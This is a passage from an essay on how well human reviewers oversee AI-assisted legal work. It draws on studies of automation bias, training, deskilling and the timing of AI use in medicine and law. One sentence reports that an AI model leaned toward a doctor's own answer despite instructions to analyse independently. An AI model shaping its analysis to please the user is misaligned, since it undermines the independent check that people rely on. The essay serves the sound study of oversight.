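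The physicians were generalists working alone on simulated cases, while a hospital would usually give such puzzling patients to specialists or a team. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. But the result fits with an earlier study of actual emergency cases at the same hospital, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

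Neither result directly shows how well doctors would review the AI's answers. Someone who cannot solve a problem can sometimes tell that a proposed solution is wrong. A doctor who might never think of a rare disease could still see from one blood test that the patient does not have it. Similarly, a lawyer who could not have found the best case among 100,000 judgments can read the one the AI system suggests.

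Whether review then improves the result depends on how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers and how often they spoil right ones. If *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *r* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones, then

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *a* × *s*

If a system is right 83% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but makes a tenth of its right answers wrong, the final accuracy is 83.2%, so the review achieves almost nothing. If the system improves to 95% and the reviewer stays the same, review lowers accuracy to 88%. For review to help, the reviewer has to be about five times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer when the system is 83% accurate, and more than 19 times as likely when it is 95% accurate.

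This problem is serious when reviewers rely on their own impression of an answer, but much smaller when they can verify it. A lawyer who opens a cited judgment will hardly ever conclude that a real case does not exist, so *s* is close to zero. Even if 99% of an AI system's citations are correct, a lawyer who corrects nine out of ten false citations and wrongly rejects one in a thousand real ones will raise the figure to 99.8%. The lawyer doesn't need to be better than the AI at legal research to do this.

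Some decisions also have no correct answer, so an AI system can't be better than a person at finding one. Whether the company should accept $300,000 depends partly on how much it dislikes risk and whether it wants to keep buying from the supplier. An accurate forecast of the trial would help, but the client still has to choose, and a lawyer has to make sure the AI's advice reflects what the client wants.

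### Whether overriding the AI helps or harms

Green found evidence that people sometimes make results worse when they override an algorithm. Research from 2026 suggests that people reject too much good advice and accept too much bad advice.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, a person and an AI system judge separately, and another person breaks any tie. When the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, people given its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time. The tiebreaker method was more accurate overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

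When the AI was wrong, however, the tiebreaker method scored about 12 percentage points lower than people with AI advice and 17 points lower than people without it. So seeing wrong advice seems to have lowered people's scores by about five points, roughly the effect expected from automation bias. A firm therefore cannot choose a review method by its average score alone. If the rare errors are the ones that make a client lose their home, the firm may do better with the method that catches more of them, even if that method also rejects more correct answers.

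*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them considerably on the questions it got right. It did not meaningfully help on the rest, where people adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

This complicates firms' plans to let AI handle the easy work and send people the cases it is unsure about. Firms most need someone to disagree with the AI in those cases, but the people who saw its answers in this experiment mostly didn't disagree.

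*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better result in a legal task, where people checked whether claims met a series of legal requirements, with or without an AI tool. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the defendant does not respond, so there is usually nobody on the other side to point out mistakes. The tool did better than people working alone on every requirement, and people using the tool generally did better still. They caught most of its mistakes, but followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had got right.

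So weaker reviewers can improve the work of a stronger system. The contrast with the low-confidence questions may be related to how the researchers divided the work. A reviewer checking whether the file contains proof that the defendant received the claim knows what to look for, while someone choosing between two plausible answers to a hard question may not. The studies also differed in their subjects, participants and AI models, so this explanation needs a direct test.

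### Whether better design would solve the problem

Defenders of human oversight reply that the sceptics' objections apply to badly designed arrangements rather than to oversight itself. If a partner has one hour to review a brief and no way to see what the AI left out, the firm should change the arrangement. In a checklist for people who oversee automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) says that the effectiveness of oversight "depends significantly on how it is designed". Wagner and Kuebler (2025) want organisations to move beyond simple human approval, towards arrangements in which people and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses. Datoo wants firms to give lawyers the capability, authority and time to exercise judgment.

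The reply is plausible, and the default judgment study supports it. But if its defenders blame every failure on bad design, no failure could count against human oversight. They need to specify what a good design is before they see the results.

A firm could test a new review design by adding known errors to real drafts, as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays. Someone who is not reviewing the drafts would insert the errors, keep a list and make sure none reached a client or a court. The errors should include false citations, missing documents and clauses that are plausible but wrong. The firm would then compare its usual review with the new design, which might give the partner three hours, a list of legal requirements to check and a sample of the documents the AI set aside.

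Several results together would support the reply:

- Reviewers using the new design catch many more of the errors than those using the old one.
- They do not spoil so many correct passages that the final work is worse than what the AI would have produced alone.
- The improvement lasts for months, under ordinary deadlines, after the reviewers have come to trust the tool.
- Junior reviewers reject bad drafts even when a senior colleague is waiting for them.

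The test would have to be fairly large. If reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual, which would make the results look too good at first. But if the firm kept planting errors permanently, the extra care might last too.

A firm would learn much more from the results than from its own approval records. A partner who approved all 400 AI drafts last year may have had an excellent tool or may have stopped reading them, and the records would look the same either way.

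The sceptics could still be right in practice where careful review costs too much. Suppose the best-designed review of a brief takes five hours of verification and three hours of the partner's time. If an agent saves a trainee three days of drafting, the firm still comes out ahead. But however well the firm designs its review, it can't afford to check each of Garfield's £7.50 demand letters carefully. The protection would have to come from the firm's processes, and a solicitor would still be responsible for letters that nobody had read.

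## Do training and experience make a better overseer?

A firm that has a person review AI-assisted work usually chooses someone with long experience or a licence to practise, and may send them on an AI course first. A reviewer can have knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how AI fails or a formal qualification without having the other two.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 Indian contract cases in an area where an amended statute gives courts less discretion over whether to make a party perform a contract. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 31.7% of the cases, often because it applied the rule from before the amendment. It rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A specialist in Indian contract law would recognise the old rule. A lawyer from another field might not, but she would look up the current statute if she knew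 that AI systems can miss amendments and still sound certain. Her licence would not help her spot the mistake, although the risk of losing it might make her more careful.

*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) distinguishes noticing that something has changed from judging whether it matters. An AI summary might use "will" where the contract has "shall". A reader who knows that AI systems reword their sources may notice the change, but needs to know some contract law to judge whether it affects the client's rights.

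General legal training is enough to catch some subtle errors. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might produce a plausible answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it. Any lawyer who read the case could find the mistake.

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research. That is probably too strong when the reviewer is a specialist. A lawyer who has argued late-delivery claims for ten years knows the leading cases and may notice that one is missing without searching again, because her memory doesn't depend on the AI system. Her memory wouldn't help with the manager's email in the contract case, because a lawyer can't know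 from experience what is in a client's files.

### How experienced readers respond to wrong advice

The best-known comparison by level of experience comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right, the moderately experienced ones 25% and the very experienced ones 46%.

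If the same rates applied to a batch of legal documents with 20 AI errors, inexperienced reviewers would miss 16 and very experienced ones 11. Experience would prevent about a third of the misses, which is worthwhile, but most of the errors would still reach the client. The estimate is shaky because only five of the radiologists were very experienced.

A larger study by Yu and colleagues (2024) found that years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists would benefit from AI assistance when reading chest X-rays. The two results are compatible because an expert who resists bad advice may also resist good advice. Dratsch and colleagues isolated the cases where the advice was wrong, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI help.

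Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the topic, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. Experience might therefore lead reviewers to correct more of an AI system's errors but also to change more of its correct answers to wrong ones. A firm that counts the errors its senior lawyers catch, but not the ones they introduce, will overrate them.

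The problem also arises with advice from people. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians saw X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either AI or a person. All of them were susceptible to wrong advice, whichever label it had.

In law, most experiments have compared stronger and weaker students instead of junior and senior lawyers. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) tested students on law school exams with and without GPT-4, then the best available model. With GPT-4, students at the bottom of the class improved greatly, while those at the top did worse. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of AI help with realistic legal tasks, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

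Newer tools did better. Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six tasks, such as writing to a client and drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent, a tool that draws on legal sources (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work (LawNext, *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve*, 2025).

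GIPA's *The evidence underneath* (2026), a review of research on AI and learning, reports that the students in the trial rated the AI about equally helpful on all six tasks, although the real benefit varied widely and was zero for drafting a confidentiality agreement. People who can't tell where an AI system helped them are unlikely to know which parts of its work to check most carefully. Experienced lawyers might judge this better, but the trial didn't include any.

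### Whether AI training reduces errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the patients.

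About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who were offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed suggestions in half of their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed suggestions did no harm in the other cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

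Twenty hours of training did not protect these doctors from bad advice. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30.

A follow-up trial suggests that warnings about a particular answer can help even physicians who already have general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the output of three different AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

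The legal equivalent would be a warning beside a specific citation in a brief. A course can teach an associate that AI systems sometimes misstate cases, but the warning shows her which case to check first. She shouldn't skip a case just because it has no warning, since the models that produce the ratings may make the same mistake.

Much of the evidence on training in law concerns confidence. In Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026), a training provider cites a survey of 200 legal professionals in which more than 80% of teams had broad access to AI tools but less than a third were very confident about using them for legal work. Firms whose tools go unused will want more confidence, but for oversight it matters whether lawyers become confident in the AI or in their own ability. GIPA describes a survey of 319 office and professional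 workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. A course that mainly demonstrates what a tool can do might therefore make lawyers worse reviewers.

None of these studies compares how many errors trained and untrained reviewers of legal work catch. A large firm could do so by giving a randomly chosen half of its lawyers a course, then testing everyone on drafts with planted errors before the other half takes it. Roth, in *Why AI governance matters*, an article for the SRA, recommends combining training with practical experience in a controlled environment where staff can experiment. That environment would also suit this test. Until someone runs it, a lawyer's course certificate is a weak reason to review their work less.

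### What a licence adds

A licence shows that a lawyer once met a professional standard, and it makes her answerable to a regulator. It was not meant to measure how well she spots errors in an AI draft. The SRA gives the example of a solicitor who supervises a far more experienced but unauthorised colleague. The colleague may be more likely to notice a bad clause.

The default judgment trial offers some indirect evidence. Its 66 participants were law students new to the task. Their 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney, covered the legal requirements they would check and included practice cases and a chance to ask questions. They then had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four.

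*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports that the court had granted default judgment in all 92 cases of one random sample, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. In the experiment, students without AI rejected the claim in eight of the 11 reviews involving such a defect, and students with AI did so in nine. Students without AI also found fault with 18% of the cases that had no such defect, compared with 9% for students with AI.

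Unlicensed students with a short course on the exact task caught many of the kinds of defect that a court had missed. Attorneys might do at least as well with a checklist and ten minutes, so this doesn't show that students are better reviewers. But a firm that gives a qualified lawyer only four minutes for the job may be paying for credentials when more time and training on the task would improve the review more.

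Long experience doesn't guarantee care either. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* mentions a federal prosecutor with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing in 2026 and resigned over it. The prosecutor had a licence and enough experience to know better, though one case can't show how often this happens.

### Losing skill through routine use

A study of colonoscopies suggests that using AI may erode experience, which firms often assume a lawyer keeps. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres had performed without AI, some before the centres adopted AI for finding growths in the bowel and some after. According to The Decoder, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones,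 a fall of about a fifth.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI might have caused the change, such as different patients or busier doctors. It also involved only one AI system. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, who might seem least likely to lose a skill.

A reviewer needs to see what the AI missed, which takes much the same skill as finding it unaided. That skill therefore still matters when the AI is always switched on, though it matters less for someone who only needs the answer, as mental arithmetic does for someone with a calculator. Budzyń and colleagues did not test how well the doctors corrected the AI's mistakes, so their ability to oversee it could have fallen by more or less than their detection did.

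Lawyers may be heading the same way. In a LexisNexis survey covered by LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026), 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they depended completely on AI to do their work. Some may have been exaggerating, but a lawyer who really can't do a task without AI has little basis of her own for judging its output.

### How tomorrow's supervisors will learn

A law partner can question an AI-written argument partly because she once wrote bad arguments and had to fix them. If AI writes the first drafts, trainees may never get that practice. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue in *The training crisis* (2026), an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, that AI targets the very work that has traditionally trained junior lawyers.

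Many practitioners share the worry. LexisNexis surveyed nearly 900 UK lawyers for its report *The mentorship gap*. According to Legal Cheek's *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers judgement* (2026), 72% named legal reasoning and argumentation as the biggest skills gap among juniors, 69% pointed to weak verification, and only 2% thought AI strengthened learning. These are opinions, and senior lawyers may have had the same complaint about juniors' reasoning long before ChatGPT.

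Experiments give a less gloomy picture. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz) tested whether using AI early in a project left students with a weaker grasp of the law. *To AI or not to AI…* (2026) reproduces their summary of the experiment. About 100 students first wrote a memo explaining an unfamiliar legal rule from a short packet of sources, some with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and some without AI. Then, without AI, all the students answered questions on the rule from memory and wrote a second memo applying it to a client's problem.

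The groups did equally well on the questions, and the AI group wrote better second memos. GIPA puts the improvement at 24%. The professors had predicted that the AI group would do worse on the later tasks.

The AI group seems to have had better notes, not a better understanding of the sources. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI group's first memos were much better. According to GIPA, once the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, AI use no longer predicted the quality of the second. The two groups also scored equally from memory, which suggests the AI group understood no more but, reassuringly, no less. Schwarcz, however, told Law360 that he believes AI helped the students understand the sources (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

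A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too little time for the students without AI to absorb the sources and write the first memo. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages and that these students took 69 minutes on average, which he took as a sign that they had enough time. An average that close to the limit could also mean that many of them nearly ran out of time.

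At the end, everyone used AI to revise the second memo. The weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse, much as in the earlier exam experiment. A capable lawyer can evidently make good work worse by accepting an AI's changes.

The Minnesota tasks took less than three hours in total, so they can't show what happens to a trainee who uses AI every day for two years. The researchers warn that new lawyers might never learn "to sit with a hard question". The closest thing to a long-term test is a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 133 lawyers from 11 American firms took part and 91 completed it. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

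Lawyers with AI wrote better drafts, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days. A gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the group to above about 65% of it. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers.

In the final task, which was closer to supervision, everyone reviewed and marked up a patent document without AI. Seniors who had spent three months working with AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, and their scores varied more widely.

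One possible reason is that the seniors knew enough to challenge the AI's drafts and learned from doing so, while some juniors just accepted them. If so, the people who most need to develop judgment get the least practice from AI, even as their drafts improve. A partner who sees only the drafts would think the juniors were learning fast.

But the finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who completed the review task, 17 who had worked with AI and seven who hadn't. For groups that small, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI stops juniors from learning, though it does show that better drafts are poor evidence of better judgment.

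AI might also teach juniors things that the old system taught badly. *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work*, a Bloomberg Government article by a law firm leader, describes AI as a co-pilot that can explain an unfamiliar provision or a theory of the case. Trainees can ask it basic questions at any hour without embarrassment. Sorting thousands of emails by hand probably teaches them a good deal in the first month but much less by the tenth.

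Law schools have started to teach legal skills separately from AI use. GIPA reports that Stanford teaches first-year students legal research and writing without AI tools for a semester, then adds AI in the next. Mark Lemley, a professor there, has students grade AI-generated answers. A firm could also have trainees write some drafts without AI and mark up AI drafts that contain known errors. It is too early to say whether such exercises produce better supervisors.

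Drafting without AI would also cost money. Suppose a trainee works on 40 briefs a year and drafts eight of them without AI. If each takes three days, that is 24 days, or about a tenth of the working year, and clients may refuse to pay for work that an agent could do in minutes. The firm bears that cost now, but the trainee may be working for a competitor by the time she supervises anyone. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others. Regulators could change this by requiring trainees to do some unaided work before they qualify.

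### Letting qualified staff work with less review

Medical experiments are better evidence that experts can follow bad advice than of how often lawyers will do so. Half of the suggestions that Qazi and colleagues' treatment group could consult contained serious errors, far more than a firm should tolerate in a tool. Lawyers will encounter errors less often and may therefore be less alert to them. But they have an advantage over a radiologist judging a faint shadow, because they can often settle the matter by checking the source. They can also reread a clause later, unlike an endoscopist, who has to notice a growth as it passes across a screen.

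Experience may teach lawyers less than it teaches radiologists, however, because a radiologist can often find out from a biopsy whether a suspicion was right. A commercial lawyer who approves a defective clause may not hear about it for ten years, or ever, if the parties don't have a dispute. After twenty years she may have seen thousands of contracts but had very little feedback on the defects she missed.

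The case for lighter review is therefore strongest when an experienced lawyer makes judgments in her own field, as the contract specialist does when advising on the settlement offer. When she reviews an AI-written lease, she is closer to a beginner, whatever her title, and should get more help.

Test results would be a better guide than job titles. If one solicitor catches 17 of 20 planted errors in AI drafts and an equally senior colleague catches nine, the firm has good reason to review the second solicitor's work more closely. It should repeat the test every year or so, because the tools change and because the first solicitor may be slowly getting worse, if lawyers are anything like the Polish endoscopists.

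## Does it matter at which stage AI enters the work?

A reviewer can judge an AI draft better if she has something of her own to compare it with, which depends partly on when AI entered the work. If she starts from a finished draft of a legal brief, for example, the draft already determines what the brief is about and which cases matter.

Lawyers can use AI to frame the question, find sources, draft, revise, and file or send the result. AI can make mistakes at any of these stages, but some are much easier to spot afterwards than others.

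### One brief through five stages

Suppose the supplier's motion in the contract case relies on a clause requiring the company to give written notice of any late delivery within 30 days. The supplier argues that the company never gave notice and so cannot sue.

The associate overlooks this and asks an AI system to show that the deliveries were late. The AI argues this very well, with real cases and accurate quotations, but the brief hardly mentions notice. A partner who reads only the brief may well approve it, since the mistake lies in the framing and no sentence is false. The partner would see the problem by reading the supplier's motion first. It would save more time if someone read the motion and the contract, and wrote down the question the judge has to answer, before anyone prompted the AI. That might take half an hour. If the partner finds the mistake after the associate has spent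 five hours verifying thirty citations, most of that work is wasted.

Now suppose the associate gets the question right, and the AI system looks for cases about notice clauses. It invents one case. It also misses a real one, in which the state's highest court held that a buyer need not give notice if the supplier already knew about the delay. Anyone who looks up the invented case will discover that it doesn't exist, but someone would have to search again to find the missing one.

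A typical drafting mistake is a sentence that claims more than its source supports. For example, if a court excused one buyer whose notice arrived two days late, the AI might write that courts do not enforce notice deadlines. A later reader would have to check the case to catch this.

Checking only the first few pages is also risky. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) used a very simplified mathematical model of how AI chooses its next words to simulate a brief based on *Mata*. The simulation produced a run of sound legal analysis and then an invented case, so a lawyer who had checked the opening would have gained confidence just before the fabrication. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real products, but a spot check takes no longer if it includes the end of the brief.

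Revision can undo earlier checks. Suppose an associate verifies a brief, then asks AI to cut it from 25 pages to 20. It shortens "usually requires" to "requires" and merges two quotations into one that no court wrote. The lawyer in *Noland* had a similar problem after asking ChatGPT to improve his own draft. The partner will probably trust the citations because the associate ticked them all off, but she did so in an earlier version. If someone kept the verified version, software could show every change in minutes, and the associate could recheck only those passages.

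Finally, an AI system that files the brief might attach the wrong document, such as the associate's notes on the weaknesses of the claim. This mistake is easy to spot, but the supplier's lawyers may spot it first. Someone has to check the version, the attachments, the recipients and the deadline before the brief goes out.

### Why a missing case is harder to find than an invented one

A reviewer can check thirty citations for invented cases with at most thirty lookups, but a search for missing cases may never be complete. If she repeats the search and finds nothing, she still doesn't know whether no such case exists or she used the wrong search terms. Random sampling won't help much either. If only one judgment in a database of 500,000 matters, a sample of 1,500 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

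A better check is to look for cases in a different way than the AI did. The associate can start from a case she knows and look at later judgments that cite it, go through the authorities in the supplier's motion, or ask a colleague who often handles such disputes. Running the same question through a second AI tool is a weaker check, since it may miss the same cases.

Software can make some omissions easier to notice. Swoopes and colleagues showed 22 legal professionals several prototypes, including one that fades the words it treats as less important instead of replacing the document with a summary. The full text stays on the screen, so a reader can still check the faded words. This could help a reader notice a clause that a summary would have dropped, but not a court judgment that the system never retrieved.

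The professional rules do little to reveal missing cases. The code of conduct cited in the SRA's warning notice requires solicitors to draw the court's attention to relevant cases "of which you are aware". A solicitor whose AI tool missed a case was not aware of it, but may still have failed to serve the client competently. In American courts, opposing lawyers often find what a brief left out, but they have no reason to look for a decision that would help the other side. The company in the example could lose the motion and never learn that a winning case existed.

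### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), published when AI systems were much weaker than today's, tested cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. The software might make them commit to an answer before seeing the advice, show the advice only on request, or make them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did. However, people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

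Most such experiments tested members of the public, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise it.

Radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its findings from the start did better, but only marginally, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. Recording a provisional diagnosis did not make the task take longer.

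More recent results are mixed too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through a case themselves. Doctors who worked alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising their answers. Doctors who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which a patient would care about most.

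The researchers also saw signs in the transcripts that the AI sometimes leaned towards the doctor's answer, even though they had told it to analyse each case before considering that answer. A lawyer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep her own conclusion out of the prompt.

The tiebreaker method in *Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem because the person and the AI never see each other's answers. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, although it did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. The method is expensive because 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a tiebreaker. It also works only for questions with few possible answers. A firm could use it to decide whether an email is relevant to a claim, but not to write a 20-page brief, because two briefs written separately will never match.

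*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment closest to writing a brief. Its 393 participants imagined they were city council members deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company that had contaminated the local water, in return for a clean-up plan. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

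Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| When participants could use the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
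| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they started without it. The effect of timing clearly depended on how much time people had, but the differences between the 30-minute groups were not statistically significant on their own, so the 30-minute result is only a trend.

Other measures suggest why starting alone might help. Given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main point of about two documents, while those without it recalled three. A reviewer who remembers fewer documents is less likely to notice when a draft leaves one out. Extra time also led people who started alone to think of about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, but it added almost none for people who had the chatbot from the start.

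With 30 minutes, participants who consulted the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who didn't use it at all, but were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer and then added arguments in its favour. A lawyer who has spent a week arguing one side could benefit in the same way from asking AI what the other side will say.

The participants were not lawyers, they had half an hour rather than two weeks, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. No published experiment seems to have varied whether AI is used early or late in legal writing. The Minnesota experiment with law students is somewhat reassuring about early use, but in its last step, revising with AI made the stronger memos worse, which suggests that late use is not safe in itself. Asking AI for a rewrite can damage passages that were already right, whereas if a lawyer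 asks for criticism, her text stays the same until she decides to change it.

Together, these experiments support working briefly on the question before opening the AI tool, which takes far less time than writing a full draft unaided. They don't justify a rule that lawyers must always work first and consult AI second. If the deadline is two hours away, the associate may do better using AI from the start, but she should then be less confident that she would notice what it left out.

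### Where breast screening puts the AI

Breast screening offers much larger studies of where to put AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram first, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

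Nearly 106,000 women took part, half of them in the AI group. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) presents the trial's final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed. These interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 12% fewer. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still passed the trial's main test, which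 was whether AI support was no more than 20% worse. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was also significantly higher in the AI group (80.5% against 73.8%), with no rise in the false alarm rate.

An interval cancer is much like a missing precedent, because nobody can see the mistake on the day the reader signs off. The trial could count these cancers because the researchers followed the women for two years. A law firm could similarly record every important authority that a judge or opponent raised and its brief had missed. The record would still leave out helpful cases that nobody found.

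A German study of about 462,000 women at 12 sites tested AI at two stages of mammography screening (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Before anyone read the mammograms, the AI system tagged those it rated very unlikely to show cancer as "normal". If a radiologist later called a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

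Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077 and rejected the rest, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and the overall detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI than without it. But the study was not randomised. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the company that makes it took part in the study.

The tags may have affected how carefully people looked. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. Some of that gap is probably because clear images are quicker to read. Spending less time on tagged mammograms may also have been sensible, since radiologists found only 20 cancers among about 155,000 of them in the AI group. But that count excludes any cancers that both the AI and a hurried radiologist missed.

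In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. One radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as the standard two radiologists. These studies show that AI can be useful at several points, but not which point is best, because they compared AI with ordinary practice and not one position for AI with another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises readers not to use its own pooled average of three trials, including MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, because the trials addressed different questions.

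The German safety net would be easy to copy in legal research. The associate would do her own search first, and the AI would then look only for important authorities she had missed. In Germany, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. If one suggested case in 11 mattered and each took ten minutes to read, the associate would need just under two hours to find it, which would be worthwhile for a $500,000 claim.

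### How litigators stopped reading everything

Litigators faced a similar choice long before generative AI. When a company had to hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit, its lawyers traditionally searched for keywords and read whatever came up. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searching on about 40,000 documents from a large lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%. They could not tell from the many relevant documents they had read how many others they had missed.

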